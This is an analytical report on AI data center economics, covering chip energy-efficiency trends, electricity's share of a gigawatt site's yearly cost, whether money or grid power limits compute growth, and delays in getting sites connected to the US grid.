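Computers have become more energy-efficient for as long as they have existed, though the pace has slowed. From 1950 to 2000, their efficiency doubled every 1.57 years (growth of 55% a year), a trend known as Koomey's law. Since 2000, it has doubled every 2.6 years (30% a year).

Physics limits how little energy a microprocessor of the present kind can use per operation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that such processors could become between 50 and 1,000 times more efficient, with a median of 200. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips would reach the low end of that range in about 12 years and the median in about 16. At 26% a year, they would reach the low end in about 17 years. The limit therefore hardly affects forecasts to 2030. It matters more for forecasts to 2040, and progress could slow well before chips reach it.

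Efficiency gains outside the chip will run out sooner. PUE can't go below 1.0, so a site at 1.4 can gain at most 40% more power for computing, which is about one year of chip progress at the faster rate. Google, with an average PUE of about 1.1, has only 10% left to gain. EPRI estimates that eliminating all the overhead in servers would at most double efficiency, equal to two or three years of chip progress. Most large training runs reach only 30–40% of their chips' peak speed, so better utilization could add more, but EPRI found no clear trend in utilization. Larger clusters may make high utilization harder to reach because they spend more time moving data between chips.

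### Record sites since 2024

Newer data on single sites can be used to check these trends. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record for IT power at a single AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold growth per year. The record rose from 237 MW at Google's Papillion site in August 2024 to about 946 MW at Colossus 2 in June 2026. By late November, Colossus 2 had reached 1,246 MW.

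The recent growth rate of 2.3 times a year is faster than before. The Summit supercomputer had the highest power capacity of any AI system in January 2019, at 13 MW, and Epoch AI gives 280 MW for Colossus in 2025. That is growth of about 1.65 times a year, while the trend for all leading clusters over the same years was 2.0 times a year. However, the recent rate is based on only six record-setting steps, and growth from the first to the last of them was 2.1 times a year.

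Computing capacity has grown faster than power. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. Dividing that by power's annual growth factor of 2.3 gives an efficiency gain of about 1.4 times a year, which matches the higher estimate for chips.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Because Epoch AI infers the compute of most sites from their power, the 1.4 partly reflects its own assumptions about chips. The two trends also end at different dates and follow different sites. Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta took the computing record in October 2025 with 321 MW, while New Carlisle kept the power record with 398 MW. When Epoch AI randomly varied its data within their likely errors, the growth in computing capacity ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. With power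 growth held at 2.3 times a year, efficiency could have done anything from staying flat to more than doubling each year.

Comparing xAI's two Memphis-area sites avoids some of these problems, because the company disclosed the types and numbers of chips at both. Colossus had 100,000 H100-equivalents on 139 MW of IT power in September 2024, or about 720 per MW. Colossus 2 had 1.1 million on 946 MW by the middle of 2026, or about 1,160 per MW. Compute per MW therefore rose 62% in 22 months, or 30% a year, which is about what the step from the H100 to the B200 would give. This is only one pair of sites, but it suggests a growth rate near the middle of the range for chips.

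Sites under construction suggest that power will grow more slowly for a while. Epoch AI's September projections put the largest site at 1,676 MW in January 2028 (Meta's Hyperion) and 2,263 MW that May (Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin). That is growth of about 1.6 times a year from June 2026. With efficiency improving 30–40% a year, the largest site's computing capacity would grow 2.1 to 2.2 times a year, well below the recent rate of 3.3 times. Developers could exceed this rate by expanding sites or speeding up construction, but Epoch AI considers delays more likely.

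Its June projections for computing capacity are more optimistic. They put Hyperion at 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, enough to bring the record back toward its earlier trend. At 1,676 MW, that would be 2,200 H100-equivalents per MW, nearly twice the figure for Colossus 2 a year and a half earlier. Efficiency would have to improve by about 50% a year, faster than either long-run estimate for chips.

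## How much of the cost of AI compute is electricity

Electricity makes up about 7% of the yearly cost of a large AI data center in the US, according to Epoch AI's cost model. Other published figures run from 2% to 55%, mostly because analysts divide the electricity bill by different totals.

### A gigawatt site, line by line

Epoch AI models a site with 1 GW of IT power that costs $8.5 billion a year. It assumes that a large cloud company such as Google or Amazon owns the site, that all the servers are Nvidia GB200 NVL72 racks, which hold 72 chips each, and that all the power comes from the grid.

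On average the equipment draws 71% of its capacity, and the PUE is 1.14. Over a year the site uses

1 GW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours = 7.1 terawatt-hours (TWh)

At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), the electricity costs $590 million. The price is an average of 2024 state industrial rates, weighted toward states with more data center projects. The power usage effectiveness (PUE) used here is lower than the 1.3 for the sites Epoch AI tracks because it is a yearly average, while the 1.3 is a ratio of capacities. A PUE of 1.3 all year would add about $80 million.

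The factor that annualizes a purchase price is called the capital recovery factor. It is the fraction of the price that an owner has to earn each year to get the money back, plus a return on it. For a life of n years and a yearly cost of capital r,

capital recovery factor = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

To get a yearly cost, Epoch AI multiplies the price of servers and networking by 0.24 and the price of the facility, which lasts longer, by 0.13. A 9% cost of capital gives these factors if servers last 5.5 years and facilities 14. Spreading the price of servers and networking evenly over 5.5 years, with no return on the money, would give a factor of only 0.18. For $26 billion of servers and networking, the 9% cost of capital therefore adds about $1.5 billion a year, two and a half times the electricity bill.

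| Item | Purchase price | Yearly cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $26 billion | $6.2 billion | 73% |
| Construction | $12 billion | $1.6 billion | 18% |
| Electricity | – | $0.59 billion | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and other costs | – | $0.1 billion | 1% |

The last row is what remains of the $8.5 billion, and rounding in the other rows could hide another $200 million. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's data, puts all operating costs at $0.9 billion a year. That would leave about $0.3 billion for operating costs other than electricity.

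### What would change the share

Here is how the result changes with the inputs:

| Case | Electricity | Total per year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | 7% |
| Electricity at twice the price | $1.2 billion | $9.1 billion | 13% |
| Equipment at full load all year | $0.83 billion | $8.7 billion | 10% |
| Servers last 3 years | $0.59 billion | $13 billion | 5% |
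| Servers last 7 years | $0.59 billion | $7 billion | 8% |
| On-site gas at 10–15 cents per kWh | $0.7–1.1 billion | $8.6–9.0 billion | 8–12% |
| On-site solar and batteries at 27 cents | $1.9 billion | $9.8 billion | 19% |

The site's annual cost depends far more on how long the servers last than on the price of electricity. Doubling the electricity price adds 7% to that cost. If the servers last only three years, the site costs $4.5 billion more per year, which is over seven times the electricity bill.

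*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, also found that electricity prices have a modest effect. It estimated that a 100 MW data center would be worth about $10 billion to its owner over its life, and that doubling the electricity price would reduce that by $441 million. Ostrovsky argues that companies willing to pay for chips can probably pay for power too, though they may not be able to get it in time.

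Epoch AI leaves out on-site generation, which costs more than grid power in most places. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) models off-grid power for sites across the US. For 100,000 chips in West Texas, solar panels and batteries would supply electricity at 27 cents per kWh, or 33 cents with conventional alternating-current wiring. Electricity from gas plants of 10–20 MW costs 25–30 cents. Larger plants are much cheaper, and in eastern Colorado the cost falls by 15 cents between the smallest and largest sites. Subtracting that from the cost for small plants gives the 10–15 cents in the table, which is more relevant to a gigawatt site.

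Solar costs depend heavily on the longest cloudy spell, because the batteries have to last through it. Newkirk and colleagues compared a dry site in Colorado with a foggy one in northern California that gets about the same sunlight over a year. Power cost 21 cents at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California one. At 61 cents, electricity would be 35% of the total cost in Epoch AI's model. Grid prices vary less. Newkirk and colleagues use 5.5 cents for Houston and 18.5 cents for southeastern California, which would make electricity's share 5% and 14%, respectively.

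The on-site figures in the table are probably somewhat low. Newkirk and colleagues assume that servers draw 86% of their maximum power on average. At Epoch AI's 71%, the owner would have to spread the cost of the power plant over fewer kilowatt-hours, so each would cost more. Their prices are also in 2022 dollars, which leaves out inflation since then. Much of the cost of on-site electricity is itself capital spending on panels, batteries and turbines.

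### Why published shares differ

Using only Epoch AI's figures, electricity can be anything from 7% to two-thirds of the cost:

| Costs included | Electricity's share |
|---|---|
| Operating costs only | 66% |
| Everything except servers and networking | 26% |
| Servers, networking and electricity | 9% |
| The whole site | 7% |

Cottier and colleagues found that energy averaged 9% of the cost of frontier training runs when they counted only hardware and energy. Epoch AI's model gives the same share for those costs. When Cottier and colleagues also counted experiments and research staff pay for four models, energy's share fell to 2–6%. That lower range is useful for budgeting a model's development but of little use for data centers, because hiring more researchers reduces electricity's share without changing the cost of the compute.

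Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the cost of electricity with revenue, which includes profit. They put electricity at under 5% of revenue in their main scenario and under 10% for US AI data centers in general. Their 100 MW site earns nearly $200 million a month. Even running 100 MW of equipment at full load all year, with their PUE of 1.15 and price of 7.5 cents per kWh, would cost only $76 million in electricity, or about 3% of revenue.

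The consultancy McKinsey gives a much higher figure, with utilities accounting for 55% of costs at a data center in eastern China. However, it modeled a company that rents space to customers who bring their own servers, so its figure excludes the servers, which are the most expensive part of the site. Epoch AI's model gives 26% when servers and networking are excluded, about half of McKinsey's figure. Power and cooling equipment is cheaper in China, which helps explain the remaining difference.

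Some estimates cover similar costs but assume more expensive electricity. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts electricity for one GB200 rack at $105,000 a year, and the cost of building and equipping the rack's share of the data center at $4.5 million. The electricity figure matches a 120-kilowatt rack running at full load all year at 10 cents per kWh. With Epoch AI's capital recovery factors, electricity is 9–10% of the yearly cost. With Epoch AI's assumptions about load, cooling and price as well, electricity falls to $71,000 a year, or just under 7% of the yearly cost.

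Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers, expects a 1 GW site with the coming Vera Rubin chips to have a yearly power bill of $1.3 billion and hardware depreciation of about six times that, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Electricity would then be 14% of the two costs combined. But if the site uses a full gigawatt nonstop, that bill works out to 15 cents per kWh, nearly twice the price Epoch AI uses. The investment firm New Street Research, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, puts depreciation at seven times the cost of electricity. In Epoch AI's model, depreciation is about eight times the cost of electricity if servers lose their value evenly over 5.5 years, and the ratio is nearly eleven with the return on capital included.

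In a June 2026 blog post, *AI Electricity use* (John Q, 2026), the economist John Quiggin assumed that electricity made up 25% of the roughly $8 billion OpenAI spent in 2025 to serve its users. At 10 cents per kWh, OpenAI would have used 20 TWh. The 25% share is hard to reconcile with hardware prices. In Epoch AI's model, using 20 TWh a year would take 2.8 GW of IT capacity, which would cost about $24 billion a year, three times what OpenAI spent.

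OpenAI also rents most of its compute, and rent includes the owner's profit, so electricity should be a smaller share of OpenAI's spending than of the owner's costs. An H100 in a large cluster needs about 1.5 kilowatts, which costs 12.5 cents an hour at Epoch AI's electricity price. That is 5% of the $2.35 hourly rent on a one-year contract in March 2026. Quiggin used his estimate to argue that AI's electricity use in 2025 was small, and a lower share would strengthen that argument.

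### Why dollars per watt determine the share

For each watt of IT power, let E be the yearly cost of electricity, A the annualized capital cost and O all other yearly costs. Then

electricity's share = E / (E + A + O)

In Epoch AI's model, each watt of IT power accounts for 7.1 kWh of electricity use a year, which costs $0.59. Annualized capital costs are $26 × 0.24 + $12 × 0.13, or $7.80, and other annual costs are about $0.11. Electricity is therefore $0.59 of the $8.50 total, or 7%.

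The formula does not include FLOP. Converting E, A and O to costs per FLOP would divide all three by the same number, the FLOP that a watt of capacity performs in a year, so electricity's share would not change.

Hardware is getting cheaper per FLOP/s, but each FLOP also needs less energy, so energy's share of the cost does not necessarily grow. The two identities in the first section give hardware cost per watt as energy efficiency divided by price-performance (e / p), so the cost per watt falls only if price-performance improves faster than efficiency.

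If price-performance improves 30% a year and efficiency 40%, servers and networking cost 8% more per watt each year, and electricity's share falls from 7% to about 5% after five years. With the fastest estimate for price-performance (49%) and the slowest for efficiency (26%), the share rises instead, to 12%. This case is deliberately extreme because it combines a price-performance estimate from 2023 to 2025 with an efficiency estimate from 2010 to 2023. Both calculations hold electricity prices, server life and all other costs per watt constant.

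### Is the share rising?

The leading systems give no clear sign of it. In the table below, the first two rows use cost and power figures from Pilz and colleagues, and the last two use figures from Epoch AI and Foxconn. To isolate the effect of hardware prices, the last column applies Epoch AI's electricity costs and 0.24 factor to all four:

| System | Hardware cost per watt of facility power | Electricity's share of hardware plus electricity |
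|---|---|---|
| Summit, 2019 | $15 | 11% |
| Colossus, 2025 | $23 | 8% |
| GB200 site, 2026 | $20 | 9% |
| Vera Rubin site (racks only) | $32 | 6% |

From Summit to Colossus, hardware cost per chip rose from about $7,200 to $35,000, while power per chip rose from 470 to 1,500 watts. Hardware cost per watt therefore rose from about $15 to $23, and electricity's share of the total cost fell. But Oak Ridge reportedly got a discount on Summit's chips. If chips make up half of the hardware cost, as they roughly do in Cottier and colleagues' data, Summit would have cost about $20 per watt without the discount, which would remove most of the increase.

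The cost estimates are also rough. Pilz and colleagues allow for a factor-of-three error, so Colossus could have cost $8 to $70 per watt, which would put electricity's share between 3% and 20%. They estimate that dollars per watt fell by about 5% a year across all leading systems, though it rose from Summit to Colossus and the overall trend is uncertain. Where they estimated both cost and power from chip counts, dollars per watt mostly reflects the price and power rating they assigned to each chip.

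The Vera Rubin figure comes from Foxconn's projection of 3,557 racks per gigawatt at $9.1 million each, a total of $32 billion. The figure assumes the gigawatt is facility power. If it is IT power, the racks cost $25 per watt of facility power, still more than the GB200 site's $20. This suggests hardware is getting more expensive per watt, though one company's projection is weak evidence.

The current version of Epoch AI's model puts the yearly cost at $8.5 million per MW of IT power, 21% less than the $10.8 million in the earlier version. With the same electricity bill, electricity's share would have risen from 5.5% to 7%. The drop doesn't measure how prices changed, because Epoch AI changed the size of the site, the servers and several cost inputs at once. The earlier version described a 100 MW site with Nvidia's DGX H100 servers.

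These data make it unlikely that electricity has gone from a minor cost to a major one since 2019, but they can't show whether its share of the cost has risen or fallen by a few percentage points.

Electricity prices could change electricity's share of the cost faster than hardware prices do. Wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to Ostrovsky. If a data center's whole electricity bill rose that much, electricity's share would go from 7% to 12%. Wholesale power is only part of that bill, so the actual increase would be smaller.

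### How far other costs would have to fall

Everything except electricity costs $7.9 billion a year in Epoch AI's model. Those costs would have to fall to three times the electricity bill for electricity to make up a quarter of the total, and to the same amount as the bill for it to make up half.

| Electricity price per kWh | Share now | Fall in other costs needed for 25% | Fall needed for 50% |
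|---|---|---|---|
| 8.34 cents | 7% | 78% | 93% |
| 16.7 cents (twice the price) | 13% | 55% | 85% |
| 27 cents (West Texas solar) | 19% | 27% | 76% |

At the grid price, cheaper chips alone can't make electricity most of the cost of AI compute. An H100 sells for $30,000 and costs an estimated $5,300 to manufacture, or about 18% of its price. If chips are half of the cost of servers and networking, and their prices all fell to 18% of today's level, electricity would rise to only 10% of the total. Even if all servers and networking were free, electricity would be 26%, because the owner would still have to pay for the building and its equipment.

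With other costs unchanged, electricity would have to cost 37 cents per kWh to make up a quarter of the total and $1.12 to make up half. Solar power with batteries can cost more than 37 cents in cloudy places, but the grid and gas prices above are all far lower.

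## How to tell whether money or power is the limit

A developer can build only as much compute as its money and its power both allow. Combining the two identities from the first section gives

C = min(M × p, P × e)

(compute capacity = the smaller of money × FLOP/s per dollar and power × FLOP/s per watt)

M is everything the developer can spend on a site, so p has to cover the building as well as the hardware. P is the power the developer will have by the date of the forecast, which may be much less than a utility has promised. If chips are scarce, the formula needs a third term, the number of chips the developer can get times the speed of each.

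### The dollars-per-watt test

Power is the binding constraint if P × e is smaller than M × p, which is the same as

M / P > e / p

The developer will run out of power before money if its budget per available watt is higher than the cost of building a watt of capacity.

Epoch AI puts the cost of a data center at $44 billion per GW of server power, or $44 per watt, with $30 billion going to IT hardware and $14 billion to everything else. Suppose a developer has $100 billion. If it can get 1.5 GW of server power, it has $67 per watt, so power is the limit. Filling the site costs $66 billion and leaves $34 billion unspent. If it can get 3 GW, it has only $33 per watt, so money is the limit. The $100 billion pays for 2.27 GW, and the other 0.73 GW goes unused.

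The budget per watt and the cost per watt have to use the same kind of power. If the 3 GW is facility power, which costs about $30 per watt, the developer's budget of $33 per watt is more than enough, and power is the limit.

Better chips help in different ways depending on the limit. A chip that does 40% more computation per watt at an unchanged price per FLOP/s raises the hardware cost per watt from $30 to $42, because each watt now runs 40% more hardware by value. The other $14 stays the same, so the total is $56 per watt. The table compares this chip with one that is 40% better per dollar but no more efficient:

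| Chip | 1.5 GW on offer | 3 GW on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Current chip | 1.5 GW for $66 billion | 2.27 GW for $100 billion |
| 40% more FLOP/s per watt | 40% more compute, for $84 billion | 10% more compute, on 1.79 GW |
| 40% more FLOP/s per dollar | Same compute, for $53 billion | 24% more compute, on 2.82 GW |

With 3 GW available, the efficient chip still adds 10% more compute because the developer needs less building and cooling for each FLOP/s. Without that saving, it would add nothing. A better chip can also change which limit applies. With 2 GW available, the developer has $50 to spend per watt. That is more than the $44 the current chip requires, so power is the limit, but less than the $56 the efficient chip requires, so money becomes the limit after the switch. Compute rises by 25%.

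Outsiders rarely know a company's M and P, but they can look for what is idle. Chips in storage suggest a shortage of power, while powered buildings without chips suggest a shortage of chips or money. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes internal emails obtained by Business Insider. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion a month after that. It was storing some of the racks because several US sites lacked the power to run them. At $30 billion per GW, Amazon needs about 100 MW of additional server power each month to run $3 billion of new racks.

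This is good evidence that power was the limit at those sites, but it doesn't show that Amazon had plenty of everything else. An Amazon spokesperson called storing finished racks best business practice, and some storage would make sense even if utilities delivered power on time. Long Yue (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, says Amazon takes racks early partly because it fears losing them to competitors, which suggests that chips are scarce too. Amazon's free cash flow over the previous year was also negative, at −$7.6 billion.

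### The scarcity value of power

The minimum rule treats power as a fixed amount, but developers can often get somewhat more by paying more. A cost formula handles this better:

effective cost per FLOP = capital cost per FLOP + (electricity price + scarcity value of power) × energy per FLOP

The scarcity value of power is how much more than the ordinary price a developer would pay for extra power, because chips or money would go unused without it. It is zero if money is the limit, but if power is the limit, it equals the profit the developer could make with one more kilowatt-hour.

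For example, Newkirk and colleagues value an hour of H100 time at $2.40, based on an index of rental prices. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, overhead included, the scarcity value is then:

1. The chip earns $2.40 an hour.
2. Its share of the servers and networking costs $0.96 an hour, and its share of the building about $0.25.
3. Electricity costs $0.125, at 8.34 cents per kWh.
4. This leaves a profit of $1.07 on 1.5 kWh, or 71 cents per kWh.

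A developer in this position would pay up to 71 cents per kWh on top of the ordinary 8.34 cents. If it already has the chips and an empty building, it has to pay for them either way, so it would pay up to $1.52 per kWh extra. Both figures assume that customers rent the chips around the clock. If customers rent them only 70% of the time and the chips draw the same power, the 71 cents falls to 23 cents.

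The next table applies the formula to the H100 and to an imaginary chip that uses half as much energy per FLOP but has a 25% higher capital cost. Costs are per 10^18 FLOP, which takes an H100 about 42 minutes at 40% utilization:

| Cost per 10^18 FLOP | H100 | Efficient chip |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $0.84 | $1.05 |
| Electricity | $0.09 | $0.04 |
| Total if power is plentiful | $0.93 | $1.09 |
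| Scarcity value of the energy used | $0.74 | $0.37 |
| Total if power is scarce | $1.67 | $1.46 |

The H100's electricity bill is 9 cents in both cases. The other 74 cents is profit the developer could have made by using the same energy for something else. Losing that profit is a cost of choosing the H100, and it raises energy's share of the effective cost from 9% to 50%. Energy per FLOP can therefore decide which chip is better even though electricity is only about 7% of a site's yearly cost.

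### Choosing and retiring chips

In the example, the efficient chip costs 18% more per FLOP than the other chip when power is plentiful and 12% less when power is scarce. The two chips cost the same per FLOP at a scarcity value of about 32 cents per kWh. When power is scarce, the seller of an efficient chip can also raise its price and capture part of the scarcity value. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said in September 2026 that the company tracks every gigawatt of available land, power and buildings in the world, according to The Information's *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck*.

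The best chip can differ between countries for the same reason. Weijin Research argued that the US lacks power while China lacks efficient chips, in a November 2025 piece that the newsletter ruima published in translation. If that is right, a Chinese developer using inefficient chips would need some extra electricity, while an American developer using them would get less total compute from its limited power.

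Scarce power is also a reason to retire old chips sooner, because they use watts that newer chips could use better. When power is plentiful, an owner should keep a chip as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost.

xAI's two Memphis-area sites give a sense of the numbers. Replacing the hardware in Colossus with that of Colossus 2 would raise its compute from about 720 to 1,160 H100-equivalents per MW of IT power, a gain of 440. At Epoch AI's prices, the new servers and networking would cost $6.2 million a year per MW, or about $14,000 for each H100-equivalent added. Building a new site and leaving the old one running would cost only about $7,300 for each, because all 1,160 would be additional.

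So replacement makes sense only if the owner can't get power for a new site. Even then, the decision is close. At $2.40 an hour, an H100-equivalent earns $21,000 a year if customers use it constantly, but $14,700 if they use it 70% of the time.

Spacecraft designers have the same problem, since every watt in orbit is expensive. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives a formula for how far installed chips fall behind. If no chips fail, and the best available efficiency improves at a continuous rate g, then over T years

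compute relative to always having the newest chips = (1 − e^(−gT)) / (gT)

The e in this formula is the mathematical constant 2.718, not energy efficiency. If efficiency improves 40% a year, g is 0.34. Chips kept for four years do 55% as much computation as constantly updated hardware would with the same power, and chips kept for 5.5 years do 46%.

Owners do not seem to be retiring old chips in large numbers, though. Long Yue quotes an October 2026 note in which a Goldman Sachs trader says that even the A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, still rents for a good price. Old chips can stay in use while Amazon has GB300 racks in storage because customers have contracts for particular chips, and GB300 racks need liquid cooling, which many older buildings lack. High rents show only that working compute is scarce, which could result from a shortage of either chips or power.

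### What a year of delay costs

Developers who are short of power can usually get it eventually, so they have to decide how much to pay to get it sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would cost their 100 MW US data center $543 million, more than the $441 million cost of doubling its electricity price. Both figures are losses from the site's life-cycle value of about $10 billion, the present value of all the cash it will bring in minus what it spends.

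The modeled site uses Nvidia GB200 chips, and its owner pays for it from its own cash. The chips rent for $10 an hour at first, and customers use them 70% of the time. The owner replaces them every four years over the site's 12-year life, after which the site is worth eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Future cash is discounted by about 6% a year, after inflation. The results are averages of two cases: the owner either waits for a grid connection or starts with on-site gas power.

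The discount rate explains nearly all of the $543 million. If everything the site earns and spends happens a year later, its $10 billion value is divided by 1.06, a loss of $566 million. The loss is much smaller than the roughly $2.4 billion the site would take in as revenue during a full year at its starting prices, because the delayed owner still gets the revenue and pays for the chips, but does both later.

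This makes the estimate too low for a company that has already bought its chips. At Epoch AI's prices, 100 MW of idle servers and networking would cost about $620 million a year, more than doubling the loss. The estimate also leaves out any lead an AI company loses to competitors.

However, $10 an hour is a high price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues based it on a May 2026 on-demand rate of $10.50, and large customers on long contracts pay less. In their model, 5% more revenue raises the site's value by 8.5%. If lower revenue reduces the value at the same rate, then at a starting price of about $8.90, a one-year delay would cost $440 million, the same as doubling the electricity price. Below that starting price, doubling the electricity price would cost more than the delay. Their finding that speed matters most therefore depends on compute staying very profitable.

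If their figures are right, a developer could pay up to 2.2 times the normal electricity price for the life of the site to start a year earlier. Their normal price is 7.5 cents per kWh, so the limit is nearly 17 cents. Large on-site gas plants, at 10–15 cents, would be worth it if they saved a year. Solar power with batteries in West Texas, at 27 cents, would have to save about two years to be worth it.

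The developer can pay much more if it needs the expensive power only until the grid connection arrives. A site with 100 MW of IT power uses at most about 1 TWh a year, so $543 million comes to at least 54 cents per kWh used in the extra year, not far below the 71 cents in the H100 example.

Newkirk and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs $2.1 billion for 100,000 H100s, or $1.6 billion per 100 MW, which is three times the Carnegie figure. They add the rental value of all the computing time lost during construction to the cost of energy, which gives a "speed-adjusted" cost per kWh. With this adjustment, the fastest option in their model, off-grid solar with batteries and direct-current wiring, is the cheapest in 85% of US locations, although it rarely is without it.

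That result assumes that the chips are already there. If the developer can postpone buying the chips and the building, it avoids about $1.21 of the $2.40 loss for each hour of delay, leaving a loss of $1.19. Solar would then beat the grid in fewer than half of the locations, because in half of them it wins only if an hour of chip time is worth more than $1.61. For a company like Amazon that already has racks in a warehouse, the full $2.40 is closer to the actual loss.

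### Can money always buy power?

Some analysts argue that companies rich enough to buy the chips will always find the power. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) makes the fullest case, which has four steps:

1. Power is cheap compared with chips.
2. AI companies can therefore outbid other buyers and pay for expensive kinds of generation.
3. Their money will bring more power.
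4. A shortage of power therefore makes compute more expensive but doesn't put a ceiling on it.

The claim about cost is right, because tripling the electricity price would raise a site's yearly cost by only 14% in Epoch AI's cost model.

Outbidding other buyers works where there is something to bid for. AI companies could buy other customers' places in turbine makers' order books, and some already choose gas turbines that can cost over 50% more than the usual kind but arrive sooner. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* notes that xAI rented mobile gas generators for its Memphis site at far higher unit costs than a large power plant's. CSIS, a Washington think tank, presents the rental as a sign of how scarce power is, but it is equally good evidence that a company in a hurry could buy some.

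Grid connections are harder to buy, because utilities and grid operators mostly handle requests in a queue and a developer can't simply pay more to go first. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest letting companies trade places in the queue, so that developers of the most valuable projects could pay to connect sooner. They also cite industry insiders who say that two-thirds of data center requests disappear when developers have to pay a fee. Many of the requests ahead of a serious developer may therefore be speculative, but the developer still has to wait until grid operators remove them.

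The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that higher payments bring more power. In *AI for AI*, Crosier, Onghai and Sircar (2026) observe that data centers are already driving up electricity prices without a matching increase in supply. In their model, an investor deciding how fast to build power plants has reason to be cautious because demand forecasts may be wrong, projects may fail, and building too much would lower the price every plant earns. A data center developer can remove some of this risk by signing a long contract or owning the plant itself, but it still needs turbines, transformers and permits. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* identifies the main obstacle as the wait to connect data centers and power plants to the grid, rather than a shortage of energy.

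Epoch AI adds up the power that different sources could provide by 2030. The two turbine makers that publish figures plan to build over 200 GW of gas turbines worldwide by then. Existing US grids could support another 76 GW of data centers if those data centers cut their yearly use by 0.25%, at times when the grid is strained. Together with solar, this looks like enough for the 100 GW that Epoch AI expects US AI to need. However, the total covers a whole country over five years, and other customers will take many of the turbines. It doesn't show that any given developer can get a gigawatt next year.

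CSIS concludes the opposite, that electricity is the binding constraint on AI computing in the US. Much of its evidence is about the near term. It reports that large cloud companies can't power all the chips they have, and that a gas project ordering its equipment in 2025 was unlikely to run before 2030. The two views are closer than they look, because Epoch AI also expects power shortages to delay construction by "months — but not years".

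A delay of a few months makes a large difference to a forecast for a particular date. The power of the largest site has recently grown by a factor of 2.3 a year, so if every project slips by six months, the largest site on any given day has 34% less power than the trend implies. However, delays slow growth only if they keep getting longer. If each 2.3-fold increase takes 14 months instead of 12, growth falls to a factor of about 2.0 a year.

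Over the next year or two, power is close to a fixed limit, so the minimum rule fits this period best. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that US projects take about 18 months from approval to first operation with on-site power and 30 months with a grid connection. Most of the power that developers will have in the next year or two is already under construction, and more money can add only a little to it, as xAI did with its generators.

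About two to five years ahead, developers can order turbines, build solar farms and choose sites with spare power. Paying more will get them more power, but slowly and at rising prices, so a forecaster should use the cost formula with a positive scarcity value. The shortage will probably last longest for the largest single sites, since finding 5 GW in one place is harder than finding 1 GW in each of five places.

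The case that money can buy power is much stronger beyond five years, because manufacturers have time to expand their factories and utilities have time to build new lines. If they do, the scarcity value should fall toward zero. But they will build only if they expect demand to last and governments allow the construction. A forecaster who uses spending alone for the 2030s is assuming that both conditions will hold.

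## How fast data centers can get power

Most large US data centers run on grid power, and their owners can wait years for it. A new site can overload lines and transformers that also serve other customers, so the grid operator has to study it before the utility connects it. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) describes the process:

1. The developer files a connection request and joins a queue.
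2. The grid operator simulates power flows at peak demand with the new site included, and estimates what upgrades the grid would need and what they would cost.
3. If the developer accepts that cost, the operator works out how to make the physical connection and gives another estimate.
4. The developer signs a connection agreement, and the utility builds the upgrades.

New power plants go through much the same steps in a separate queue. The median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Studies and negotiations take up much of that time. For agreements signed in 2023, the median wait from request to agreement was 34 months.

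Because joining the queue costs little, developers request more connections than they will use, sometimes several for the same project. They have withdrawn 72% of the requests they made since 2000. A withdrawal can force the operator to redo the studies for projects further back, because those studies assumed the earlier project's upgrades would be built. In one extreme case, a new study raised the upgrade costs of a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started operating.

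The queue for data centers is crowded too. In October 2025, developers were seeking connections for 143.5 GW of data centers in ERCOT, the grid that supplies about 90% of Texas's electricity. Total demand there has never exceeded 85.9 GW. If these developers withdraw as often as other applicants have, about 40 GW will remain.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the wait for a data center at about 30 months from approval to first operation. The 55-month figure is for power plants, so forecasters shouldn't use it for data centers. Utilities often miss their dates, though. *US Grid Constraints*, a report by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a typical case in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027 and later changes the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. In many cases the utility pays no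 penalty for being late.

### Energy, peak capacity and connections

Operators size the grid for a few hours of very high demand each year, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. In Texas in 2024, 42% of capacity went unused half the time, according to Works in Progress.

But a data center also runs during those few hours, when the grid has little to spare. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate how much more demand each US grid region could serve at its peak:

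spare capacity = reliable supply − peak demand − required reserves

Reliable supply counts only the power that the grid can depend on from each plant when electricity is scarce. By this measure, the US adds about 15 GW a year, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade, and other customers need some of it. SemiAnalysis expects new US data centers to need 21 GW in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. By its figures, spare capacity is already close to zero and will be negative by 2027.

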